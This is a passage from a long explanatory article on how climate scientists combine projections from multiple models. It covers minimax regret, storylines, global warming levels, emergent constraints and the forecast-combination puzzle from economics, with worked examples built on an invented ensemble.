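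An envelope avoids the problem of near-copies, because a duplicate of model C does not change the ends of the range. But it depends heavily on the most extreme models. In the invented ensemble, dropping models E and F lowers the average by about 0.5°C and the top of the range by 1.5°C. Someone still has to decide which models are plausible, and that decision affects the range more than it affects an equally weighted average.

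### The reply that planners need odds

The usual objection is that people can't make decisions with a range alone. An authority building a sea wall has to choose its height, and a higher wall is worth its cost only if the extra protection is likely enough to be needed. Smith and Stern (2011) say that sound policymaking often means managing risk, and ask how scientists can help with decisions that people must make now.

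If scientists report a range without probabilities, planners will assign their own, which may be worse than the scientists' would have been. A planner who receives only the range 2.2°C to 4.4°C might take the midpoint, 3.3°C, as the best guess. That figure depends only on models A and F, the two most extreme in the ensemble, so the other four have no effect on it.

Critics of ensemble probabilities can accept that planners need to judge likelihoods, but they object to presenting those judgements as something the models have established. An expert who says "I would bet two to one against more than 4°C" invites questions about the reasons, whereas a percentage from a computer looks like a measurement. Expert judgement still doesn't help a planner who has no confidence in anyone's odds and has to choose anyway, a situation for which economists have developed rules.

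### Treating every credible model as possibly right

The economist Charles Manski applies an idea from statistics called partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Suppose that 80% of the people in a survey answer a question and half of them say yes. If nobody knows how the other 20% would have answered, the share of all those surveyed who would say yes is between 40% and 60%. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range.

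When some people don't answer a survey, researchers can still get a single figure by assuming that those people are like the ones who did. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, warns that stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. He thinks climate scientists face the same trade-off. Several models are compatible with the evidence, and a weighted average of them gives one answer only because someone assumed the weights.

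In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (2021), Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed choosing climate policies without assigning any weights to the models. Manski was blunter in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), writing that the earlier paper had argued for abandoning multi-model ensemble analysis.

The proposed rule uses regret, which is the extra cost of a policy compared with the best available policy if a particular model is right:

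regret of a policy under a model = cost of the policy under that model − lowest cost of any policy under that model

The planner calculates each policy's regret under every model and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Economists call this rule minimax regret.

Suppose a government has to choose between a weak and a strong climate policy. The costs below include the policy and the damage from the remaining warming.

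| | Low model | Middle model | High model | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of weak policy | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of strong policy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret of weak policy | 0 | 0 | 4 | **4** |
| Regret of strong policy | 2 | 1 | 0 | **2** |

The strong policy is the safer choice, because it costs at most 2 more than necessary, while the weak one could cost 4 more. A government that looked only at the middle model would choose the weak policy, because it is cheaper in that model.

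Minimax regret is less cautious than minimising the highest possible cost. If the strong policy cost 8, 8 and 8.5 under the three models, its highest cost would still be below the weak policy's 9. But it would save only 0.5 if the high model were right and cost 7 more if the low one were, so the weak policy would be the better choice under minimax regret.

### What minimax regret leaves open

Much of the benefit in this example comes from calculating the costs separately for each model, not from the regret rule. If the three models count equally, the average cost is 4.3 for the weak policy and 4 for the strong one, so choosing the policy with the lowest average cost also leads to the strong policy. Averaging the warming before calculating the costs would hide how steeply damage rises under the high model.

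The two approaches can lead to different choices when the high model is improbable. If it has a 10% chance of being right and the other two have 45% each, the expected cost is 2.7 for the weak policy and 3.65 for the strong one. The strong policy has the lower expected cost only if the high model's probability is above 27%, with the remainder split evenly between the other two. Under minimax regret, the strong policy is the choice whatever the probability. Manski would reply that the rule is for cases in which nobody can credibly say whether the high model's probability is 10% or 30%. That is a good reason to use the rule for regional rainfall, but a weaker one for global temperature, where several kinds of evidence suggest the hottest models are unlikely to be right.

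Another weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. For example, a third policy might bring a net gain of 2 under the low model, cost 3 under the middle one and cost 20 under the high one. Its largest regret would be 15, so it would not be chosen. But it would lower the best available cost under the low model from 1 to −2, which would raise the strong policy's largest regret to 5. The weak policy's largest regret would stay at 4, so the weak policy would now be chosen.

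Minimax regret needs no weights, but its most important limit for climate projections is that someone must still decide which models are credible enough to include. Without the high model, the weak policy is cheaper in every remaining case, so minimax regret would choose it. Near-copies no longer matter, since ten versions of the middle model would give the same regrets as one, but a single model at the edge of the range can determine the policy.

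Manski accepts that the planner must first list the possible states of the world, and says the list should rest on credible theory and data. He notes that decision theory does not deal with possibilities missing from the list. If all climate models share an error, the truth may be missing from it. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory of decisions to climate policy when the models themselves may be wrong.

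### Minimax regret with six real models

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the rule to six CMIP5 models. They reduced each model to one number, the warming it projects for every trillion tonnes of carbon people emit, which ranged from about 1.6°C to 2.4°C.

The researchers were also unsure how to compare present and future costs. Economists do this with a discount rate, which makes a cost count for less the later it occurs. At 2% a year, damage of 100 in 50 years counts as about 37 today, and at 7% as about 3. DeCanio and colleagues considered seven rates, from 1% to 7%, which gave 42 combinations of model and rate. They worked out the best policy for each combination, added the option of doing nothing, and calculated the regret of all 43 policies under every combination.

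They repeated this for nine assumptions about the costs of climate damage and of cutting emissions. Every time, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was designed for a 2% discount rate and one of the three most sensitive models. In seven of the nine cases, it kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive model was right. The two exceptions both assumed the most expensive emission cuts.

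These results depend on a deliberately simple model of the economy. Manski lists several uncertainties that the model leaves out, including future emissions without climate policy. The choice of climate models still matters because the rule repeatedly selected policies designed for the sensitive half of the ensemble. Screening out those three models would also have removed the chosen policies.

### Storylines

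Planners can also use separate projections without a formal decision rule. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how the climate could change, such as a shift in the path of winter storms and its effects on one region's rivers. It explains what would have to happen and what would follow, without assigning a probability.

Suppose half of the models project that winter storms will move north and a river basin will get 20% less rain, while the other half project that the storms will stay where they are and the basin will get 20% more. The average shows no change, which none of the models projects. A water company could instead test its reservoirs against two storylines, one in which the storms move north and one in which they stay. It would then know what to watch for and might find a plan that works in both cases.

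Storylines keep related changes together. A storyline with a dry winter also includes the winds and temperatures that would accompany it, whereas separate averages of rain, wind and temperature may describe a climate that could never occur. The main weakness of storylines is that someone has to select them. A company that sees only two may overlook a third, and a vivid but improbable storyline can attract too much attention.

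### Comparing models at the same warming

Another approach separates the effects of warming from its speed. Researchers compare models at the same global warming level, such as 2°C, whenever each model reaches it, instead of comparing them all in 2100. One way is to find the first 30-year period in which a model's average global temperature is at least 2°C above its pre-industrial value, and use the model's regional climate from that period.

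The invented ensemble shows how this keeps hot models in use. Each model is assumed to start at 1.4°C of warming in 2025 and warm at a constant rate to its 2100 value.

| Model | Warming by 2100 (°C) | Reaches 2°C | Reaches 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2081 | after 2100 |
| B | 2.5 | 2066 | after 2100 |
| C | 2.7 | 2060 | after 2100 |
| D | 2.9 | 2055 | after 2100 |
| E | 3.9 | 2043 | 2073 |
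| F | 4.4 | 2040 | 2065 |

Even if model F warms much too fast, its rainfall in a world 2°C warmer may be realistic, so researchers can use its results for 2040 alongside model A's for 2081. Hausfather and colleagues therefore suggest the method as an alternative to screening. The method also makes the results less dependent on the emissions scenario and on the arbitrary choice of 2100 as the end date.

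The table also shows that the method doesn't determine when the world will reach a given level of warming. A city that knows how much heavier its rain will be at 2°C still needs a separate estimate of when that level will be reached to decide whether to enlarge its drains by 2040 or 2081. *Limiting global warming to 2C would not ‘rule out’ extreme impacts* (Tandon, 2026) gives the IPCC's central estimate under current policies as 2052, with a range from 2037 to 2084. Estimating the date again requires deciding how to combine the models, but only for global temperature, the quantity with the best evidence.

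Two climates with the same average temperature can also differ. Hausfather and colleagues mention that the speed of warming and the distribution of aerosols can affect the outcome. Sea level, for example, will be higher if the world reaches 2°C slowly than if it gets there quickly, because oceans and ice sheets go on responding for centuries.

An average at a high warming level can include only the models that reach it. In the invented ensemble, only the two hot models, E and F, reach 3°C by 2100, so the average at that level would come entirely from them. Researchers often use a very high emissions scenario so that more models reach the chosen level, but some may still not warm enough.

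### How much can differ at 2°C

Comparing models at the same level of global warming removes most of their disagreement about temperature, but other disagreements remain. Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026) measured these at 2°C of warming in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, using up to 42 CMIP6 models. They compared one run per model under very high emissions with the same model's climate in 1851–1900.

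For each model, they averaged a hazard over the places where it would do the most harm:

- heavy rain, measured as the wettest five days of the year, in the densely populated areas where 90% of people live
- drought in the regions that grow most of the world's maize, wheat, soybeans and rice, where a drought year is one with soil as dry as in the driest fifth of pre-industrial years
- fire weather in forests, measured by an index of heat, dryness and wind on the worst day of the year

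They then ranked the models by these averages and compared the most extreme ones at 2°C with the multi-model mean at 3°C and 4°C.

| Hazard | Change at 2°C, lowest to highest model | Most extreme models at 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | +4% to +15% | above the mean at 3°C, but not at 4°C |
| Drought | from no change to more than 50 percentage points | 10 of 42 above the mean at 4°C |
| Fire weather | +1.5 to +6.5 index points | 4 above the mean at 3°C, none at 4°C |

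In the worst case, the frequency of drought rises from one year in five to more than seven in ten. Model projections differ much less for hazards that depend mainly on temperature. For extremely warm years in the world's fishing grounds, the rise in sea temperature ranged from 1.50°C to 1.78°C across the models.

Bevacqua and colleagues kept each model's map intact because different places can't all experience their worst projection at once. If they had instead combined the highest values for each place across the models, and then the lowest, the global range would have been 80% to 290% wider. They used repeated runs of single models to check the effect of chance, and found that most of the spread came from differences between models. A medium-emissions scenario gave similar results for all three hazards.

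The comparison is easy to misread because it sets extremes at 2°C against averages at 3°C and 4°C, as the climate scientist Christian Franzke points out in Live Science's *Extreme wildfires, droughts and storms could happen even under moderate global warming*. The extremes at 4°C could be much worse. Jakob Zscheischler, one of the study's authors, likewise says in a statement from CLICCS (2026), a climate research cluster in Hamburg, that the results do not mean 2°C would be as severe overall as much greater warming.

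The drought result is also less dramatic than it appears because the difference in average drought change between 2°C and 4°C is small compared with the spread of the models at 2°C. A model therefore does not have to be extreme to exceed the 4°C average at 2°C. The finding mainly shows how much models disagree about soil moisture. Ten models out of 42 also do not amount to a 24% probability, for the reasons Stainforth and colleagues give. Fischer told Tandon that an outcome somewhere in the middle is still more likely.

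Bevacqua and colleagues note that the small set of models used in many impact studies probably leaves out both the best and the worst cases. They suggest choosing models separately for each hazard, because the model with the worst droughts is not the one with the heaviest rain. Robert Vautard, a French climate scientist who was not involved in the study, doubts that global averages of this kind suit regional plans, since the worst case for the world may not be the worst locally.

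The researchers also want specialists to examine whether the physical processes behind the most extreme projections are plausible. Until then, they want planners to test crops and food supplies against the ten severe drought projections, while accepting that some of the models behind them may be wrong.

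## Does fit to the past predict future change?

Weighting and screening both assume that models which match the past better will also be closer to the truth about the future. A planner who keeps every model's projection separate doesn't have to make this assumption, because they don't need to know which model is best. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2023), in *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant to skillful future projection*, split the assumption in two. They consider it very reasonable to have less confidence in a model that simulates the past badly, but they think it is not obvious that a model that simulates the past well makes more reliable projections.

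The second assumption is true only if two conditions hold. First, across the models, the feature of the past that researchers compare with observations must be related to the change they want to project. Otherwise, choosing models by that feature is no better than choosing them at random. Second, the real climate must follow the same relationship as the models. Researchers can check the first condition by calculating a correlation, but they can't fully check the second until the projected period has passed.

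The evidence depends on what kind of fit researchers use:

- **Average climate**, such as a map of present-day temperature or rainfall.
- **Recent trend**, such as the speed of global warming since about 1980.
- **A physical process** tied to future warming, such as the response of low clouds to a warmer sea.

### Average climate

Knutti and colleagues measured how far each CMIP3 model's map of average temperature for 1980–1999 was from the observed one, and compared this error with the model's projected global warming for 2080–2099. The correlation was close to zero, and it was no stronger when they replaced the projected warming with ECS or TCR.

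A correlation of 1 or −1 means all the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. At individual places on land, the correlation between present temperature and local warming rarely exceeded 0.4, so present temperature accounted for less than a fifth of the models' spread in warming almost everywhere. With so few models, chance alone would have produced similar results.

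A broader measure of model quality did little better. Knutti and colleagues ranked the models on 37 observed quantities and tested whether the best ones agreed more closely about changes in rainfall. The best 11 of the 22 models had almost the same spread as 11 models picked at random. Smaller groups seemed to agree better, mainly because a standard deviation calculated from so few models tends to be too small, by about 20% for two models and 6% for five.

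Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *ClimateBench v2.0*, a proposed set of standard tests for climate models. When they scored CMIP6 models on maps of the recent climate, the two best-scoring models were the Norwegian NorESM2-MM, with an ECS of about 2.5°C, and the American CESM2, with an ECS of about 5.2°C. Keeping only these two would still leave most of the range of sensitivities in CMIP6.

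Tuning helps explain why the link between a model's fit to the past and its projected change is so weak, because a good fit may reflect careful tuning more than accurate physics. Katzenberger and colleagues give an example from CMIP6 in which errors in cloud cover partly offset errors in the amount of liquid water in the clouds. The simulated clouds' effect on sunlight and heat therefore looked more accurate than the clouds themselves. Researchers also often evaluate models against the observations used to tune them, which makes the evaluation a weaker test.

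There is little support for weighting models only by how well they reproduce the average climate when projecting global warming. This weighting has more support where the starting point limits the possible change, as with Arctic sea ice, because a model can't lose more ice than it starts with.

### Recent warming

There is a physical reason to expect a closer link between past and future warming. As long as greenhouse gases keep increasing, a model with stronger feedbacks should warm more in both periods.

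Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*, compared each model's warming trend for 1981–2017 with its projected warming under very high emissions. The correlation was 0.92 for 2041–2060 and 0.86 for 2081–2100, so the past trend accounted for 85% and 74% of the variance between models. Part of the correlation arises because they measured projected warming from 1850–1900, so it includes the warming of 1981–2017. But the trend also had a correlation of 0.82 with the transient climate response (TCR), which comes from a separate experiment.

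The starting date matters because of aerosols. Suppose model P warms by 0.4°C for each extra watt per square metre and model Q by 0.5°C. Greenhouse gases have added 3 watts since 1850, while aerosols have taken away 0.5 watts in P and 1 watt in Q. Both models then show 1°C of warming so far (0.4 × 2.5 and 0.5 × 2). If greenhouse gases add another 4 watts and aerosols stay constant, P warms by a further 1.6°C and Q by 2°C, even though the two models match past warming equally well.

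For this reason, warming since 1850 is only weakly related to TCR. But the global cooling effect of aerosols changed very little after about 1980, so the warming trend since then mostly reflects greenhouse gases. Some real models behave like Q. Britain's UKESM1, for example, shows little warming until 1980 and too much afterwards.

Tokarska and colleagues put the observed trend at about 0.19°C per decade, the same as in the invented ensemble. Seven of the ten CMIP6 models with an ECS above 4.5°C had trends inconsistent with observations, even after allowing for internal variability. Taking the observed trend into account lowered the median projection for 2081–2100 from 4.69°C to 4.15°C. The same method hardly changed the CMIP5 projections.

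To check whether the relationship was a coincidence, the researchers subtracted each model's global trend and looked at the regional pattern that remained, such as faster warming in the Arctic and over land. Models with a high TCR tended to exaggerate this pattern too. The correlation was 0.59 across both generations of models, which suggests that the same feedbacks affect the global trend and the regional pattern.

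### How an emergent constraint works

Researchers can turn such a relationship into a projection. An emergent constraint combines a relationship found across many models with an observation of the real climate. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, describe the standard method. For the invented ensemble, it works like this:

1. **Fit a line.** Plot each model's past trend against its warming by 2100, and find the straight line with the smallest squared errors. The result is warming = 0.40 + 12.75 × trend, and the correlation is 0.97.
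2. **Insert the observation.** An observed trend of 0.19°C per decade gives 2.8°C of warming.
3. **Allow for scatter.** The models don't lie exactly on the line, which gives the projection a standard error of about 0.25°C.
4. **Allow for uncertainty in the observation.** If internal variability makes the trend uncertain by 0.03°C per decade, the projection is uncertain by a further 12.75 × 0.03 = 0.38°C. Adding the squares of the two errors and taking the root gives a total of about 0.45°C.

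The result is about half the ensemble's original standard deviation of 0.86°C. Unlike performance weighting, this method makes full use of models that match the past badly. ClimWIP's formula gives models E and F only 3% of the weight, but here they help determine the slope of the line.

### How much of the trend was chance?

In this example, internal variability causes more of the uncertainty than the scatter of the models does, and it is the main source of disagreement about the real trend. Tokarska and colleagues estimated that its effect was small, with Pacific fluctuations lowering the trend by about 0.02°C per decade and Atlantic fluctuations raising it by about 0.01°C. Even so, ending the period in 2017 instead of 2014 raised their estimate of TCR from 1.60°C to 1.71°C.

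Liang, Gillett and Monahan (2020), in *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming Constrained Using the Observed Warming Trend*, also found a good correlation between past and future warming, and the IPCC used their method in its assessed warming. The same team later argued, in *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* (2024), that projections based directly on the observed trend are too low. They focused on the eastern tropical Pacific, which warmed less between 1970 and 2022 than in most simulations. Relatively cool water there helps low clouds form, which slows global warming.

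A few simulations reproduce the observed pattern, and runs of a single model can differ widely. Liang and colleagues therefore treated the pattern as a rare natural fluctuation. They estimated how such fluctuations affect global temperature and removed that effect from the simulated and observed trends. This raised the correlation between past and future warming from 0.72 to 0.83 and moved the observed trend close to the middle of the simulated trends.

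The table shows the resulting 90% ranges for 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900.

| Method | Low emissions, SSP1-2.6 (°C) | Very high emissions, SSP5-8.5 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Models without a constraint | 1.33–3.02 | 3.45–6.32 |
| Observed trend | 1.15–2.74 | 3.30–5.36 |
| Trend without the Pacific fluctuation | 1.47–2.88 | 4.13–5.82 |
| IPCC's assessed warming | 1.3–2.4 | 3.3–5.7 |

With the Pacific fluctuation removed, the best estimates are very close to the plain CMIP6 averages. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models do not warm too strongly on average, whereas Tokarska and colleagues concluded earlier that the CMIP6 average was probably too high. Both teams accept that recent warming helps predict future warming, but they disagree about how much of the observed trend was due to chance.

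In the invented ensemble, the observed trend of 0.19°C per decade gives 2.8°C of warming. If a natural fluctuation had lowered that trend, and the underlying trend were 0.22°C, the same line would give 3.2°C. That is slightly above the plain average of 3.1°C, so there would no longer be a reason to favour the cooler models.

The higher projection depends on the Pacific pattern being temporary. If the pattern is partly a response to aerosols or Antarctic meltwater that the models misrepresent, it could continue, and the adjustment might make the projection too high. The IPCC judged that internal variability was a major cause of the pattern, which supports the adjustment but doesn't determine how large it should be.

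Another difficulty in using past warming is that the observed record can change. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2*, a comparison of simple climate models, found noticeably warmer projections when modellers used a newer version of a global temperature record, which shows more past warming. The climate's response can also change as warming continues. *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased low in historical simulations* used eight CMIP6 models' simulations of the past to estimate these two measures of each model's sensitivity. The estimates were generally too low, by 12% for both measures, because feedbacks and the ocean's uptake of heat changed over time.

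### Constraints based on physical processes

The premise is most convincing when researchers can identify a process that works the same way today and in a warmer climate. For example, when snow melts in spring, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Knutti and colleagues cite research showing that the strength of this feedback over the seasons is closely related to its strength over decades. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a similar success with Antarctic ozone, where a few key processes explained a substantial part of the differences between projections. In tests, a method that used these processes did better than the plain average.

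Constraints on climate sensitivity have a poorer record. Schlund and colleagues used CMIP6 to retest 11 of them, nearly all of which involve clouds. The test was independent because researchers had developed all 11 on earlier generations of models. The table lists six of the constraints and the share of the differences in ECS that each accounted for.

| Observable feature | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
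| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 41% | 16% |
| Response of low clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Difference in cloud cover between the tropics and southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Error in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | under 1% |
| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 31% | 1% |
| Seasonal response of low cloud cover to sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

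Eight of the 11 relationships were statistically significant in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. Five is still far more than chance would likely produce. However, with the same observations, the ranges for ECS were on average 51% wider in CMIP6, and the best estimates were 12% higher. A reliable constraint should give roughly the same answer with any generation of models.

The one large improvement is hardly more reassuring. With the CMIP5 models from the original study, the seasonal response of low cloud cover accounted for 38% of the differences in ECS. Adding 11 more CMIP5 models reduced this to 5%, but in CMIP6 it was 62%. With only a few dozen models, a correlation can depend heavily on which ones are included.

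The results may be weaker because the causes of high sensitivity have changed. In CMIP5, models differed mainly in how they represented clouds over the subtropical oceans. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean also explain some of the high sensitivities. A constraint based on subtropical clouds may therefore be accurate for those clouds but miss much of what determines ECS. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating such a result as a constraint on the process rather than on ECS.

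Other relationships may have been coincidences from the start. Caldwell and colleagues warned in 2014 that researchers can easily find false relationships when they have many possible features and few models. If a researcher compared ECS with 1,000 unrelated features, about 50 would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold, and the strongest might be mistaken for a real relationship.

Schlund and colleagues report that Caldwell's team examined 19 published constraints on ECS in 2018 and considered only four credible. The team judged the others implausible or could not test them with its method. When it applied five constraints from older models to CMIP5, only one passed. By this standard, the link between recent and future warming is unusually strong because it appears in both CMIP5 and CMIP6 and has a clear physical explanation.

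### What wrong weights cost

Seasonal forecasting shows what can happen when researchers have too little evidence to set the weights. In an experiment published in 2010, Weigel and colleagues combined two systems for forecasting summer temperatures, one from the European weather centre ECMWF and one from the UK Met Office. They had about 40 years of past forecasts to compare with the actual temperatures.

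The equal-weighted average was more accurate than either system alone, and weighting the systems using all 40 years of data improved accuracy further. But forecasts weighted using less than 20 years of data did worse than the equal-weighted ones, because the short record made it too hard to separate skill from luck.

A simple calculation shows why poorly chosen weights can increase the error by more than good weights reduce it. Suppose two models have unrelated errors, typically 0.3°C for the first and 0.4°C for the second.

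| Weights (first model, second model) | Typical error of the average (°C) |
|---|---|
| 64%, 36% (the best possible) | 0.24 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.25 |
| 36%, 64% (the wrong way round) | 0.28 |

Compared with equal weights, the best weights reduce the error by only 0.01°C, while swapping them between the two models increases it by about 0.03°C. A researcher who often confuses the better model with the worse one should therefore weight them equally.

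Climate researchers have a harder task than seasonal forecasters because they have one record of recent warming instead of 40 separate summers, and they want to project a climate unlike any in that record. Weigel points out that formulas which work well now may fail in a warmer climate, and that feedbacks which are small today, such as those in the carbon cycle, may become important. Studies found that even within the past century, models that did well in one period were only slightly more likely to do well in another.

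### Tests with one model as the truth

Perfect-model tests can show which kind of past fit would have helped if one of the models were the real climate. Li and colleagues used them to compare several kinds of fit for projecting summer warming in China by 2041–2060 under very high emissions. They treated 118 runs from three models, with high, medium and low climate sensitivity, as the truth, so they could separate skill from the luck of a single run. They then weighted the remaining models with ClimWIP's formula.

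Weighting models by the temperature trend for the whole region improved the projections most, while weighting by average temperature did not improve them. Trends at individual grid points were a poor guide because internal variability affects them strongly. Weighting by the regional trend in real observations left the projected warming at about 2.3°C but narrowed the 90% range by 18%, mainly by lowering its upper end.

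Liang and colleagues also tested their method on each model in turn. Using the past trend made the projections more accurate, and removing the Pacific fluctuation improved them further. Under very high emissions, the 90% ranges contained the "true" warming about 90% of the time. Under low emissions, the ranges were slightly too narrow.

These results support using recent trends only if the real climate behaves like the models. The tests can't establish whether it does, as the invented ensemble shows. A line fitted to five of its six models predicts the sixth model's future warming from its past trend. When each model is left out in turn, the typical error is 0.33°C, compared with 0.94°C for the plain average of the other five, so the method seems to work very well.

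Suppose that all six models lack a feedback that has had no effect so far but will add 0.7°C by 2100. The projection for the real climate would be 0.7°C too low, but the test would still give 0.33°C because it uses only the models' own numbers. It would give the same result if the missing feedback added 2°C. Only observations of the real climate can reveal an error that every model shares.

### Tests against new observations

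The historical simulations in CMIP6 end in 2014, and modellers developed and tuned those models with earlier data. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore propose reserving all observations from 2015 onwards for testing. This period is short, but it includes nearly a third of all warming to date.

To estimate how much data for 2015–2025 could improve projections, one study treated the simulated climate of a Norwegian model as the truth and tried to predict its warming by 2050. The predictions came from a very simple climate model in which climate sensitivity and the strength of aerosol cooling were uncertain. With data up to 2014, a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling fitted about as well as a low sensitivity with weak cooling, so the projected warming was uncertain by almost a degree. Adding the 2015–2025 data roughly halved the variance, reducing the standard deviation by about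 30%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the period's average temperature, because the trend within a single decade depends too much on chance.

This idealised test of global temperature treated only one model as the truth, and regional changes will be harder to predict. Watson-Parris and colleagues also warn that a single number such as the average warming can't reliably rank models, because a better model may score worse by chance. They use it only to flag models inconsistent with the observed warming. They call it a "working hypothesis" that a model with good scores on the other tests will also be more accurate in 2050.

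In a trial with 24 CMIP6 models, Canada's CanESM5, Britain's UKESM1 and South Korea's KACE warmed too fast after 2014. The first two are the models British Columbia leaves out of its standard set. But some of the mismatch with observations may come from the models' inputs. The simulations did not include the 2020 cut in sulphur in ships' fuel, which reduced aerosol pollution, or the water vapour that the Hunga Tonga volcano sent into the upper atmosphere in 2022.

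The proposed tests also include the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when the planet was roughly 5°C to 7°C colder than today. A model that is too sensitive simulates this period as too cold. CESM2 is among the best models at reproducing the present climate, but simulations of the ice age helped researchers trace its high sensitivity to flaws in its small-scale cloud formulas.

The trial also revealed an error that a perfect-model test could not have detected. Satellites show that the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has grown since 2015. Every model the researchers could compare with the satellite data underestimated this increase, by about half.

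## What research on combining forecasts says

Climate scientists can't yet test their model weights against the climate of 2100, but economists can check a growth forecast within months, and epidemiologists can check theirs within weeks. Both can therefore compare the accuracy of weighted and plain averages of forecasts. The plain average usually does about as well as the weighted one, and often better. Whether this supports weighting climate models equally depends on why the plain average does so well and whether the same reasons apply to climate models.

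### The best weights for two forecasts

Much of this research goes back to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, reprinted in Granger's *Essays in Econometrics* (2001). They argued that the worse of two forecasts may still contain independent information, because it may be based on data that the better one leaves out, or on a different assumption about how the variables are related. They warned that a difference in assumptions alone doesn't guarantee that a combination will beat the better forecast.

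Suppose that neither forecast is systematically too high or too low and that their errors are unrelated. If the first forecast has weight *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, the error variance of the combination, which is its average squared error, is:

error variance = *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂²

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the error variances of the two forecasts. Raising *w* slightly increases the first term at a rate of 2*w*σ₁² and reduces the second at a rate of 2(1 − *w*)σ₂². The total is smallest when these rates are equal, which gives the best weight:

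*w* = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 2, the better one gets a weight of 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. The combination then has an error variance of 4/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2 = 0.67. With equal weights, it is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.75. Plain averaging therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over the better forecast alone.

Forecasters would need to know the right weights to gain the remaining quarter, but in practice they have to estimate them from past errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show how much this estimation increases the error. If the estimated weight is right on average and unrelated to the errors of the new forecasts, the combined forecast's error variance rises by the weight's squared standard error times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In this example, the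 variance of the difference is 1 + 2 = 3.

| Standard error of the estimated weight | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0 (the weight is known) | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 |

Once the standard error of the estimated weight exceeds about 0.17, equal weights are better than estimated ones. An error of that size, such as estimating the weight as 0.5 or 0.83 instead of 0.67, isn't unusual.

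When forecasts are similarly accurate, estimated weights need more past outcomes to beat equal weights, and the possible improvement is smaller. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give the approximate rule that estimating weights for *m* forecasts from *T* past outcomes raises the error variance of the combined forecast by a fraction (*m* − 1)/*T*. For two forecasts with error variances of 1 and 2, estimated weights break even with equal weights after about eight outcomes. With error variances of 1 and 1.2, breaking even takes about 120 outcomes, because even the best weights reduce the combined error variance only from 0.550 to 0.545.

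Correlated errors make the problem harder. If the errors in the first example had a correlation of 0.8, the best weights would be 118% and −18%. The formula would use the worse forecast to correct the better one, and a small mistake in the estimated correlation could change the weights considerably.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 works in *Combining forecasts*, noted that the plain average had performed best or almost best in many studies, and asked why. In one of these studies, a 1982 competition with 1,001 economic time series, the plain average beat the other, more complicated method tested. Clemen and Winkler (1986) had also found that the plain average was among the best ways to combine four economic models' forecasts of US national output.

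Stock and Watson later named this pattern the "forecast combination puzzle". Their 2004 paper, *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set*, covered 1959–1999 and used up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on a single predictor were unstable, doing well in one period or country and badly in another. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, depended least on how well each forecast had done recently.

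The result seems puzzling because a forecaster who estimates the weights could still arrive at equal ones. The usual explanation is the estimation error in the table above. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported this explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of some of Stock and Watson's results. In one example, the plain average won, but by too little to matter in practice. They also recommended ignoring the correlations between forecasts when estimating weights, because trying to include them often does more harm than good.

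Claeskens and colleagues tested how estimating the weights affects a combined forecast's accuracy by simulating a million short series of 30 observations for each case they studied. When two forecasts were equally good, estimated weights that accounted for correlation raised the error variance by about 3–4% compared with equal weights. Estimated weights that ignored correlation raised it much less. When one forecast was much worse than the other, both kinds of estimated weights lowered the error variance compared with equal weights, by up to about 15%.

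Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would improve little on the plain average. Elliott and Liao tested this with forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They examined all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had covered more than 40 of the same quarters. In about half of the groups, the plain average was more accurate than estimated weights on data not used for the estimation. The forecasters' errors were similar in size and strongly correlated.

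They then simulated many sets of forecasts with errors of equal size and no negative correlations. Even with the best weights known exactly, the improvement over equal weights was usually below 5%. For seven forecasts, estimating the weights from 100 past outcomes would reduce accuracy by about 6%, which is more than the possible gain in nearly all cases. With 200 outcomes, the loss would fall to 3% but still exceed the possible gain in about 90% of cases.

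Some researchers dispute that errors in the weights are the main problem. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, describe work by Zischke and colleagues that points to errors in the individual forecasting models instead. But that result applies to very large samples, where estimating the weights adds little error anyway.

### When estimated weights win

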